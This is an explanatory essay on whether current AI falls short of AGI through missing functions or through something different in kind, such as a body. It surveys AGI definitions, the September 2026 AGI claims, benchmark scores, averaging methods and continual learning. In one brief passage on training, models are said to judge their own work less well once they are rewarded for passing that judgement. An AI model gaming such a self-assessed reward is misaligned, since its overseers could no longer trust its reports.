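# Is the gap between current AI and AGI a matter of missing functions or of something different in kind, such as a body?

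## What does the question ask, and what do its terms mean?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is artificial intelligence that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks, from arithmetic and translation to planning a project and knowing when to ask for help. Most earlier AI was narrow. A chess program, for example, could only play chess. The systems people now call "AI" are far broader. They write, program, solve hard mathematical problems and operate a computer through its screen. But they lack some things that an ordinary adult has. The one mentioned most often is the ability to learn from experience and retain what was learned.

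Researchers disagree about what separates current AI from AGI. Some think the gap consists of missing functions, which engineers have not yet built or not built well enough. Others think current systems are the wrong kind of thing, because they learn in the wrong way, have no body, or are not alive. Much of the disagreement comes from how terms are used. "AGI" has several definitions, "body" has several senses, and people who agree that intelligence needs a body may disagree about what it needs the body for.

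### From training to use

The core of a current AI system is a large language model, a neural network that predicts text. The network is in effect a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set by training. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer cuts a vast body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the network predict each token from the ones before it. An algorithm then compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token likelier. The weights come to encode whatever helps prediction, including the rules of grammar and facts such as the capital of Peru, without anyone writing these in. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser interviews Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks next-word prediction differs from other narrow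 training tasks because a network cannot do it well without acquiring considerable knowledge of the world.

After pretraining, a network continues text but does not reliably answer questions or finish jobs, so developers train it further. They show it good answers, collect human ratings of its outputs, and use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model attempts a task, such as writing a program that a computer can check, and the developer's algorithm changes the weights to make the kinds of attempts that earned a reward more likely. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, as the product of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, according to The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*.

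Then the weights normally stop changing. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of neuroscientists and engineers, contrasts this with animals, which adapt over seconds, hours, years and, through evolution, millennia. Language models have two time scales, a long, expensive pretraining and then fast use that leaves the weights unchanged. For example, Astra's training knowledge ends on 30 April 2026, as ynet's *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת* reported, so it was four months behind the news at release. Anything newer has to enter through the context window, the text and other input that the model can take into account at one time. Astra's window holds about 1.05 million tokens, enough for all of *War and Peace*, but it empties when the session ends, and the next session starts from the same weights.

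The harness, the software around the model, softens this. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* lists its jobs as assembling the prompt, giving access to tools, managing memory and recovering from errors. The harness runs a loop in which it gives the model a context, the model produces text, and the harness treats part of that text as a command (search for this, click there, save this note), carries it out and adds the result to the next context. An assistant that "remembers" last week's conversation usually does so because the harness saved notes and put them in the model's current context.

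The choice of harness can have a large effect on a system's score. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests whether a system can work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar, game-like environment without instructions. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, and 99.9 per cent with another harness that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. The model was the same in both runs, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out.

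It is not obvious, then, whether to judge the bare model or the whole system. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing the whole system, including its tools. Developers often keep the inner workings secret, the parts may be hard to separate, and testing the bare model would give users little information about the product they get. Burnell and colleagues concede that a model's intelligence then depends on its harness, much as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, seems untroubled by this. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he called it a detail whether memory sits in the weights or in a scratchpad, provided the system learns and adapts as one would expect. The difference matters, though, to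 anyone who thinks that real learning has to change the learner.

### What counts as AGI

Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in a 1997 article on military technology for systems that rival the human brain and can be used in practically any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined the term independently in 2001, and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book. Both meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks that people typically do, and most later definitions are similar.

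They still differ over which people to compare AI systems with. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, the "Levels of AGI" paper from Google DeepMind, use adults who have the relevant skill. For writing English, that means only literate, fluent speakers. A "Competent AGI" performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and an "Expert AGI" reaches the 90th percentile. The language models of 2023 ranked as "Emerging AGI", one level below "Competent". Burnell and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the earlier paper, propose an easier comparison group: a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. The choice matters because most adults cannot translate Hungarian, so a system that beats most adults at it may still be worse than any translator one would hire.

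These definitions judge what a system can do and ignore how it does it. A capability definition therefore cannot disqualify a system merely for lacking a body or neurons, only for failing at a task, so whether a body matters depends on which tasks are listed. Even closely related lists disagree. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which scores systems on ten cognitive abilities, deliberately leaves out motor skills and touch because the aim is to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". Burnell and colleagues also have a list of ten, but theirs includes motor movements, alongside speech and text, as one of the outputs an intelligent system may generate. The aim of measuring the mind without its actuators and sensors presupposes that mind and body can be measured separately, which some of the people who think AGI needs a body deny.

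OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues like this definition because it doesn't depend on how a system works and it suggests a way to measure AGI. But they object that some abilities we associate with intelligence, such as emotional understanding, have no clear price, and that law or custom might keep a system from doing valuable work it is capable of. The definition also leaves unclear whether AGI needs a body. A system that can't do nursing, building or harvesting is shut out of a large part of the economy, but it might still outperform humans at "most" valuable work. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include robotics, since the company shut its robotics research division in 2021.

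The broadest definitions of AGI include everything a person can do. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed the best-known test of this idea, in which a machine must enter a kitchen it has never seen and make a cup of coffee. The psychologist Gary Marcus includes a harder version, competent cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, among his five tasks for AGI. Both tests require a robot. The coffee test is appealing because it takes a lot of common sense, such as working out where the filters are likely to be, but a failure is hard to interpret. The machine may have misunderstood the kitchen, or it may have understood it and dropped the jug. A system that could talk a stranger through the job over a headset would show most of the same understanding without passing the test.

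In one of their six principles for defining AGI, Morris and colleagues say that the ability to do physical tasks makes a system more general but is not a prerequisite for AGI, whereas metacognitive abilities, such as learning a new task or knowing when to ask for help, are prerequisites. They add, in a qualification that people who cite the principle tend to omit, that a body in the physical world may turn out to be necessary for building the world knowledge behind some cognitive tasks, or may at least be one way to get it. So a system might need a body to meet the requirements for AGI even though physical skill is not one of them. Later refinements have not changed these requirements much. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticize Morris and colleagues for treating generality as a choice between "narrow" and "general", and offer five grades instead. Their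 top grade is still the full range of human cognitive tasks.

A system that did every desk job as well as a skilled professional but could not lift a cup would be AGI on the cognitive definitions and would fail Wozniak's test. It would probably be AGI on the economic definition, depending on how much of the economy is desk work. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the system and still disagree about whether AGI needs a body, because they define AGI differently. Choosing a definition would not settle whether a system without a body could become able to do all those desk jobs in the first place.

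### The claims of September 2026

The looseness of the term began to matter in practice when OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. Brockman closed the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", which Franzen (2026) used as a headline. He also told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*. In the Stratechery interview, given before the launch, he had been vaguer about the date, saying that perhaps the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. When a journalist asked whether OpenAI had officially declared AGI, he replied that AGI is not a sharply bounded, measurable threshold, as Blick's *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne* reported. The launch materials made no formal claim to have reached AGI.

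Jensen Huang heads Nvidia, whose processors OpenAI had used to train Astra, and he was less guarded. A few days later he posted that "AGI has arrived" and that 400,000 more processors were about to come online. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* noted that this was his second such declaration of the year.

The AGI Society, an organisation of researchers in the field, reviewed both statements and found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Its review, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), adds that no generally accepted empirical test exists, and considers Astra's results alongside the many tests researchers have proposed, from Turing's imitation game to Wozniak's coffee test. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result was the most striking evidence, but ARC Prize itself warned against reading it as proof of AGI because the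 test's puzzles are closed and deterministic, unlike the world. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* repeats this warning.

Brockman and Huang cannot be shown to be wrong, because they stated no threshold for AGI. Agüera y Arcas has held since 2023 that language models already are AGI, since he defines it by generality alone and treats the level of performance as a separate matter. Morris and colleagues answer that generality without reliable performance is not enough. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need the entire internet to learn. This criterion concerns how a system learns, so no score on a capability test could satisfy it. Todd compared four prominent definitions in *Do we already have AGI?* in early 2026 and judged that the systems of the time met none of them. He states the thresholds he used, but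 his verdict predates Astra, so it cannot settle the September claims either.

Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) helps identify what a speaker means by "AGI". Some people use the term for a system that does well-specified tasks under human supervision, some for one that could be left to work alone, like an employee with the office keys, and others for one that surpasses everyone. Brockman most likely meant a supervised system, while many of his critics mean one that could be trusted to work alone.

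### What "body" can mean

Fellous and colleagues define an embodied system as one that acts on its own in a feedback loop with an environment. It takes in signals through sensors and acts through actuators, and its actions change what it senses next. It has a form with physical constraints, has to cope with delays between sensing and acting, and keeps an identity over time. They write that such a system may be physical, biological or simulated. This definition is broad, and the cases it covers need separate names for the present question.

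Physical embodiment means having a body with sensors and actuators that acts in the physical world, as a warehouse robot does. Virtual embodiment means controlling a simulated body in a simulated world through the same kind of loop of sensing and acting. An example is a simulated dog that learns to walk on simulated gravel. Living embodiment means being an organism that must regulate and rebuild its own body to stay alive. A bacterium is embodied in this sense, but a warehouse robot is not, because it can stand idle for a year without taking in energy and suffer no harm.

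Computer use is a borderline case of embodiment. A system like Astra senses and acts in a loop: it sees a screen, moves a pointer, and sees what changed. But it has no body, not even a simulated one, that has weight and a limited reach and can fall over. Today's agents therefore already have a good deal of what matters for intelligence if that is the loop, but hardly any of it if that is the constraints of a body.

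### What a mind might need a body for

Suppose someone asks how heavy a full ten-litre bucket of water is. A language model can work it out by adding the mass of the bucket to ten kilograms of water. A child who has carried buckets of water before shows that she knows how heavy it is by planting her feet before she lifts it. This example can support three different claims about the body, and people arguing about AGI often switch between them.

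One claim is that a mind needs a body to acquire the ability. On this view, nobody gets a working sense of weight without having lifted things, but the body may not be needed afterwards. A builder who loses the use of his arms can still tell you which bucket is too heavy for a child. Somebody else's body might also be enough. The people who wrote the training text had carried buckets, and what they wrote about sore shoulders and wet shoes passes on some of what they learned. Whether it passes on enough is an empirical question. Evidence against the claim would be something like a system that had never lifted anything but still judged well in cases its training text did not cover, such as half a bucket of wet sand held at arm's length from a ladder.

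Another reading is that a mind needs a body to exercise the ability. This is trivially true of carrying the bucket and false of estimating its weight. Where it is true, the solution is to add a robot arm. I suspect this is what many people hear when someone says that AI needs a body, but it is the least interesting reading, because the answer depends only on whether the definition of AGI includes abilities like carrying.

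The strongest claim is that the body is part of the ability itself. Knowing how heavy a bucket is would then consist partly in the back and arms being ready for the load, and knowing that it weighs ten kilograms would be a different kind of knowledge with the same name. No written test can refute this claim, because its defender can accept that every answer is correct and deny that the answers measure the right thing. The builder who can no longer lift is a harder case. If he still knows how heavy the bucket is, working arms are not part of that knowledge, and the claim begins to reduce to a weaker one about how he learned it. If he no longer fully knows, the defender has to say what he has lost besides the ability to lift.

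"Levels of AGI" by Morris and colleagues treats physical skills as optional for AGI and leaves open whether a mind needs a body to acquire cognitive skills. The idea that the body is part of the ability does not fit the paper's scheme, which considers only performance.

Fellous and colleagues go further and hypothesise that embodiment is necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, for general intelligence. Part of their case is that humans and animals are the only intelligent agents everyone agrees on, and all of them have bodies. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because these examples leave open whether something without a body could be intelligent. All the agreed examples are also alive, so the same reasoning would support requiring a living body just as much, yet Fellous and colleagues allow a simulated one. Their better argument is that exploring and changing an environment gives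 an agent the experience from which it can build an understanding of that environment.

### Engineering gap or difference in kind

An engineering gap is one that developers can close by adding or improving components, data or training within known approaches. For example, early language models could not process images until developers added image data and the components to handle it. A difference in kind is a gap that no such change can close, just as sharpening a photograph of a meal cannot turn it into food.

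OpenAI president Greg Brockman sees the gap as one of engineering. Asked in April 2026 how far text models can go, he said "it is going to go to AGI", according to Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. A related view is that models already have the raw intelligence and lack only the scaffolding around them. Todd disagrees. He thinks some of the gaps look like gaps in basic skill, and that missing scaffolding is still a reason to say AGI is not here.

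A "difference in kind" could still be within reach of machines, since someone who thinks that AGI needs a new principle of learning may fully expect engineers to find it. The border between a missing function and a difference in kind is also blurry, because what one person calls a new principle, another may call the next component. For example, if the notes saved in a scratchpad do everything that lasting memory does for people, the absence of memory in the weights was an engineering gap and a harness has closed it. If they do not, something about learning itself is missing.

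There are five main positions. They can overlap, and a researcher may hold one about memory and another about judgement, but they lead to different predictions about a system without a physical body.

| Position | What present systems lack | Prediction for a system without a physical body |
|---|---|---|
| Missing functions | Particular abilities, such as lasting memory, that known methods can supply | It reaches AGI once engineers add them |
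| Another way of learning | A method of learning that differs from today's training | It can reach AGI, but more of today's training will not get it there |
| Interaction, which may be virtual | Experience of acting and meeting the results | It falls short on text alone; a simulated body in a rich enough world can make up the difference |
| A physical body | Contact with the real physical world | It falls short wherever an ability rests on that contact, however good the simulation |
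| A living body | An existence of its own to maintain | It falls short, and giving it a robot body does not help |

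## Which abilities do current systems lack, by the published tests?

If missing functions are all that separates current AI from AGI, researchers should be able to list them, test for them and estimate how hard each would be to add. The most detailed attempt is *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors published in October 2025. The co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models. *A Definition of AGI* scores AI systems against a well-educated adult on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, where 100 means AGI.

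### A list taken from human intelligence tests

Hendrycks and colleagues based their list on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which has shaped almost all the major IQ tests since about 2000. The theory comes from factor analysis, in which psychologists give many people many different tests and look for results that rise and fall together. For example, people who are good at one kind of number puzzle tend to be good at others, so psychologists infer that the puzzles draw on a common ability. A century of such studies has produced a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and processing speed below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

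The definition has ten broad abilities, and each is worth ten points.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a series of patterns | 0 | 7 |
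| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone introduced two days ago | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; answer questions without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say which flat shape folds into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk; repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
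| Speed | Read, compare numbers or move a pointer quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of fixing a set of questions, so testers can use the best questions available and reword them in case a developer has trained its system on the originals. Some tasks have a pass mark. A system earns both points for deduction if it gets 86 per cent of a set of logic puzzles right, which is about how well people do. For induction, testers use Raven's matrices, IQ puzzles in which one completes a grid of patterns. They present the puzzles once as pictures and once in words. On each version, a system earns no points if it does worse than the median person, one if it does better, and two if it reaches the 90th percentile.

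GPT-5 did best on the abilities a system can learn from huge amounts of text. It lost most of its points on seeing, hearing, speed, reliable recall and memory.

In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody appears to have published scores for a 2026 system. Newer systems have probably narrowed some of GPT-5's gaps. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, for instance, which testers measure with a card game whose unstated sorting rule changes without warning. Hendrycks and colleagues relate this test to ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark on which Astra did so well.

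### Why memory storage scores zero

A test of long-term storage might involve telling the system about several invented people and asking, after 48 hours' worth of other experiences, which of them was the botanist. Hendrycks and colleagues require the question to be asked in a new session, without external tools such as internet search. A model with fixed weights cannot pass under these rules, because nothing about the botanist carries over to the new session. GPT-5 scored zero for this reason, and a much more capable model built the same way would too.

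Whether that is fair depends on the ban on tools. Hendrycks and colleagues justify the ban by arguing that a system can hide a weakness by using a strength to cover for it, which they call a "capability contortion". For example, developers put long records into the context window because the model has no lasting memory, and they add a search engine because its recall is unreliable. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that long contexts take a lot of computing power and fail on work that needs days or weeks of accumulated information.

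*A Bad Definition of AGI*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that this ban gives testers no clear rule about what to switch off. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers is also using a strength, writing, to cover for a weakness in logic, yet the testers let GPT-5 do this. The critique also argues that if heavy computation makes something a contortion, training a neural network is one too. I think the objection about computation is right. The claim that long contexts fail over several weeks is a better reason for the ban, because anyone can test it by giving several weeks of work to a system that keeps notes.

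The critique's other example comes from the novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which four or five wolf-like animals form a single person by exchanging thoughts through sound. Each animal alone is only as clever as a wolf, so a tester who separated them would find no person. Someone who tests a model without its memory store may be making the same mistake. The critique's question is therefore whether Hendrycks and colleagues mean that all AGIs would score 100 per cent or only that some would. If only some would, a low score does not show that a system falls short of AGI.

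Burnell and colleagues, whose Google DeepMind framework tests whole systems, would leave the memory store attached, because they want to know how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever mechanism it uses. An assistant that keeps good notes could therefore do well on their memory tests and still get zero from Hendrycks and colleagues. But Burnell and colleagues admit that tools can spoil a test. A system that looks up the date of a battle has shown that it can search, but not that it can remember the date. They require, at a minimum, that the people in the comparison group get the same tools.

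### What a single score hides

How close a system appears to AGI can depend on how its scores are averaged. Suppose it scores 100 per cent on nine abilities and zero on the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is 90 per cent, but its geometric mean is zero, because the geometric mean is the tenth root of all ten scores multiplied together.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the arithmetic mean because it lets strengths make up for an ability that is entirely missing. He points out that human abilities depend on one another, as reasoning does on working memory. His alternative uses a family of means with an adjustable exponent *p*:

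M(*p*) = [(s₁^*p* + s₂^*p* + … + sₙ^*p*) / n]^(1/*p*)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when *p* = 1 and approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0. Lower values of *p* give even more weight to the weakest abilities. Fourati averages the results from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1, which lowers GPT-5's score from 58 per cent to 24 and GPT-4's from 27 to 7. His starting total for GPT-5 is one point higher than the one in the table.

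GPT-5 scores zero on one ability, but Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16 per cent for it because he replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. His results match a floor of one millionth of full marks. With that floor, the system with nine perfect scores would get 25 per cent instead of zero, and a floor a thousand times smaller would halve both figures. Nothing about intelligence determines which floor is right. The geometric mean also rises too much when a very low score improves slightly. If the system's worst score rose from 0 to 1 per cent, its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 63 per cent, but a system that remembers one thing in a hundred is hardly more useful than one that remembers nothing.

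Fourati also notes that GPT-5 scored between 10 and 18 per cent on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to his figure of 24 per cent than to 58 per cent. This is weak support, since there is no reason percentages on two unrelated scales should match.

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated the main objection, that a high total can hide a serious weakness. They compare intelligence to an engine whose worst part limits its power, and they warn that a system with a total of 90 per cent and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They give the abilities equal weight because nobody knows which matter most in AI systems, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. That seems better than looking for the right formula, because how much a missing ability matters depends on the job. A translator with amnesia, for example, could still translate a letter but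 could not run the office.

### How large are the remaining advances?

A profile shows where a system falls short but not how hard each shortfall is to fix. Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, and the writer Laura Hiscott try to estimate the difficulty in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), which distinguishes three sizes of advance. "Business as usual" is incremental research and engineering. A "standard breakthrough" is about as big as the step that produced the first reasoning models in 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering. A "paradigm shift" changes the whole field, as did pretrained transformers, the networks behind today's language models.

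They think business as usual will probably close every gap except long-term memory storage, which needs a standard breakthrough. They do not think any gap is likely to need a paradigm shift.

For most abilities, Khoja and Hiscott rely on how fast scores were rising. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8 per cent in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8 per cent in August 2025, against a human average of 88.9. On MindCube, which tests memory for where things are in a space, the same two models scored 38.8 and 59.7 per cent. In audio, Sesame AI, a small company, had better voice models than the leading laboratories, which suggests that the laboratories had put their effort elsewhere.

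Khoja and Hiscott's evidence on reasoning suggests that the models can do much of the reasoning in visual puzzles but have trouble seeing them, which looks like an engineering gap. On Raven's matrices, the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they got the puzzles in words instead of pictures. The models also did much worse when an engineer enlarged puzzles from an earlier ARC-AGI test without changing their logic, a change a person would hardly notice. Khoja and Hiscott have less evidence on intuitive physics, where the best models barely beat chance at telling plausible videos from impossible ones, and they mostly trust that general progress will help.

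Khoja and Hiscott considered invented facts a tractable problem because, although GPT-5 made things up in response to more than 30 per cent of questions on the SimpleQA test, Anthropic's Claude models came close to human rates. But later models still did badly on a different knowledge test. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 54 per cent of questions correctly with a "hallucination rate" of 88 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.5 answered 43 per cent correctly with a rate of 58 per cent. The article defines this rate as wrong answers divided by all answers, but Gemini's two figures would then add up to more than 100 per cent. They would make sense if the rate were the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. If so, Gemini answered more questions correctly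 than Claude but was worse at declining those it could not answer.

GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on memory storage, so there is no trend to rely on. Khoja and Hiscott instead cite the attention the problem is getting and remarks by company leaders, such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who said that many ideas close to existing ones might work. These leaders are worth listening to because their companies would have to solve the problem, but they also have an interest in sounding confident. The missing-functions view therefore has the least evidence for its most important claim, that lasting memory needs a breakthrough of ordinary size.

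Khoja's forecast depends on that claim. He gives a 50 per cent chance that a company will publicly release a model with a score above 95 per cent by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. Memory storage is worth ten points, so a system without it cannot score above 90 per cent. A system with full marks for everything else would need more than half of those ten points to pass 95 per cent.

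### Gaps that the ten scores miss

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, named three gaps at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, as NDTV's *AI Can Win Math Gold But Miss Easy Sums, Says Demis Hassabis* reported. He said current systems don't keep learning after training, can't plan coherently over years as people can, and are inconsistent. The lack of continual learning matches GPT-5's score of zero for storage. The other two gaps are hard to see in its scores.

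GPT-5 got full marks for planning, but planning is worth only one point in the definition, and the tests consist of tasks like rearranging blocks or fitting three cities and a meeting with a friend into a 14-day trip. Someone who is good at these might still be unable to plan a career or build a company. Consistency is not a separate ability. Hassabis points out that systems can win gold medals in mathematics and then make a simple mistake when someone rephrases a question. An average score can hide such mistakes, although Hendrycks and colleagues tell testers to check results with reworded questions.

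Burnell and colleagues' framework, from March 2026, is broader. It has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing outputs such as speech and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-restraint. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. They expect a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten to fail at some things most people can do.

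Their test protocol has three stages. Testers first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, preferably with private questions that no developer could have used in training, and an independent party checks the results. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults. Finally, they calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues do not combine the ten results into a total score.

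Nobody has yet published such a profile for a real system, and the ones in the paper are hypothetical. Much of the list lacks good tests, so Burnell and colleagues announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Until they exist, it is hard to say whether current systems lack these abilities or whether researchers have not measured them properly.

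Burnell and colleagues are undecided about the body. They count motor movements as a form of generation, but they leave out the details of touch, smell and the sense of temperature because they are unsure how much these matter for intelligence. They suggest a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. They do not specify how to combine task scores within a faculty, so a system that could not control a body might lose many points for generation or very few.

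*A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, August 2026) adds gaps that are easy to miss when models are tested with separate questions. The survey sorts earlier research under five headings: keeping an internal state over time, pursuing goals, self-monitoring, interacting with an environment, and learning. It reports no new tests. One study it cites found that many models struggle to revise a conclusion when given new information, and that the ability to do so often trades off against consistency.

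Akinrele and colleagues also say that models fail to keep hidden commitments. In twenty questions, for example, a person thinks of an object and keeps it in mind while answering, but a model that has not written its choice down may give answers that fit no single object. A tester could ask the model thousands of unrelated questions without noticing this failure.

### What tests on people cannot show

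Factor analysis can only find abilities on which people differ, because a score that is the same for everyone cannot correlate with any other score. Almost everybody can recognise a face, follow a simple conversation and pick up a cup, so these skills are of little use in tests that measure differences between people. A machine may therefore lack abilities that nobody thought to measure because almost everyone has them.

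Every person who has taken an IQ test had a body, so the results cannot show how much of human reasoning depends on having one, and they don't support the view that AGI needs one.

Hendrycks and colleagues give only a partial answer. They say they give reasoning no extra weight because reasoning tests predict how well people do on other tests but may not do so for AI. They also acknowledge that their list is incomplete and that they deliberately left out bodily skills. None of this shows how to find an ability that all people share. Burnell and colleagues have a better method because they also use experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients. For example, people with amnesia can learn a new skill without remembering that they practised it, which shows that learning a skill and remembering an event are different abilities, even though healthy people have both. But these patients all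 have bodies, so studying them doesn't show which abilities depend on having one.

Even a test without physical tasks could show that a system needs a body. *A Definition of AGI* includes a visual question about which way to move a suitcase's zip to close it. People presumably learn such things by closing suitcases. If physical experience is the only way to learn them, systems without bodies should keep failing such questions while improving on the rest. GPT-5 scored zero on visual reasoning, but that category also includes questions about rotated shapes and charts, so the score is weak evidence about whether a system needs a body.

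A list of abilities also doesn't show that engineers can add the missing ones separately. Hendrycks and colleagues think abilities are linked because many tasks use several of them. Following a film, for example, takes sight, hearing and working memory. Fourati argues less directly that abilities support one another, citing the finding that people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others. The finding doesn't establish that, because traits can correlate without depending on each other, as arm and leg length do.

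At least some abilities of AI systems are separable. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the score for mathematics rose from 4 to 10 and the score for hearing from 0 to 6, while memory storage stayed at 0. This supports the missing-functions view, but memory may not be separable in the same way. A developer can add audio input without changing most of what a system knows, whereas a system that learns lastingly by changing its weights has to change the same numbers that store everything it already knows.

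## Are lasting memory and continual learning engineering problems?

A new video editor has to remember facts, such as the client's name and where the old footage is. She also gets better at the job, and after six months she could not write down everything that has changed in how she cuts an interview. The word "memory" covers both, but a machine could have one without the other. The test on which GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage covered facts, such as which invented person was the botanist, and a file of notes would supply those if the testers allowed one. Continual learning means acquiring new knowledge and skills throughout use without losing the old ones, so it includes the editor's improvement as well as her recall.

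An AI assistant with a notes file can look up what happened in every past session and still do the job no better than on its first day. The reverse happens in some people with amnesia, who learn a skill but forget practicing it.

### Patel's case against the permanent beginner

The best-known statement of the problem comes from Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast and had spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools for it. He wanted them to tidy up transcripts, pick out clips to post and help him write essays. These are short tasks with text as input and output, which ought to suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten. He would accept that from a new employee, who would improve, but with a model he could only keep rewording the instructions, so he went on hiring people.

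Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student makes one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. No student learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes become, because the same person has to try repeatedly, hear the result and adjust.

Patel grants that models do learn within a session. When he rejects a model's first few paragraphs and shows it what he wrote instead, its later suggestions improve. But what it learned about his taste is lost when the session ends. Summaries preserve only part of it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, condenses a long session into a summary to save space, and Patel found that it would then undo a hard-won improvement he had made with it, because the summary had left out the reason for the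 change.

Further training could put the lesson in the weights, but Patel thinks current reinforcement learning is a poor substitute for practice, because someone has to build a set of tasks with checkable rewards for each skill. His human editors learned without such tasks, by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does.

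Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied under the essay that reinforcement learning need not be so different from what the editors do. On his account, people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and developers could train a model on the same signals. Such training would work worse today because models are not as good at judging their own work, especially once training rewards them for passing their own judgement, and because they learn less from each example. Greenblatt considers both differences of degree, and both were shrinking. If he is right, continual learning is an engineering problem, even though nobody has solved it.

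### Amodei's reply

In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview from early 2026, Patel raised the case of the video editor with Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei answered that AI might not need to learn on the job to do most of what people want from it. He said a trained model already has more knowledge than any employee about almost everything and can pick up the rest from its context. He called learning within the context a slightly weaker and shorter-lived version of what people do on the job.

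Amodei gave the example of programming, where a new engineer may need six months to get to know a company's code but a model can read it at the start of a task. Patel objected that programming is unusual because the code is itself a written memory of the work, and few other jobs have one. Amodei took this as support for his view, since it meant that reading gave the model everything the engineer would have had to learn. Their underlying disagreement was about how much of a job is on record. Amodei expects a good AI editor to study the old interviews, the edit history and the audience's comments, and to ask the staff questions. Patel's experience with transcripts and clips suggests that a lot would still be missing.

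Astra's window also holds only about one million tokens, far less than a person could take in over six months of work. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours each working day would get through about 15 million words in that time, or some 20 million tokens. The estimate is crude, because nobody reads all day, but an editor also watches hours of footage, which takes up far more room than text.

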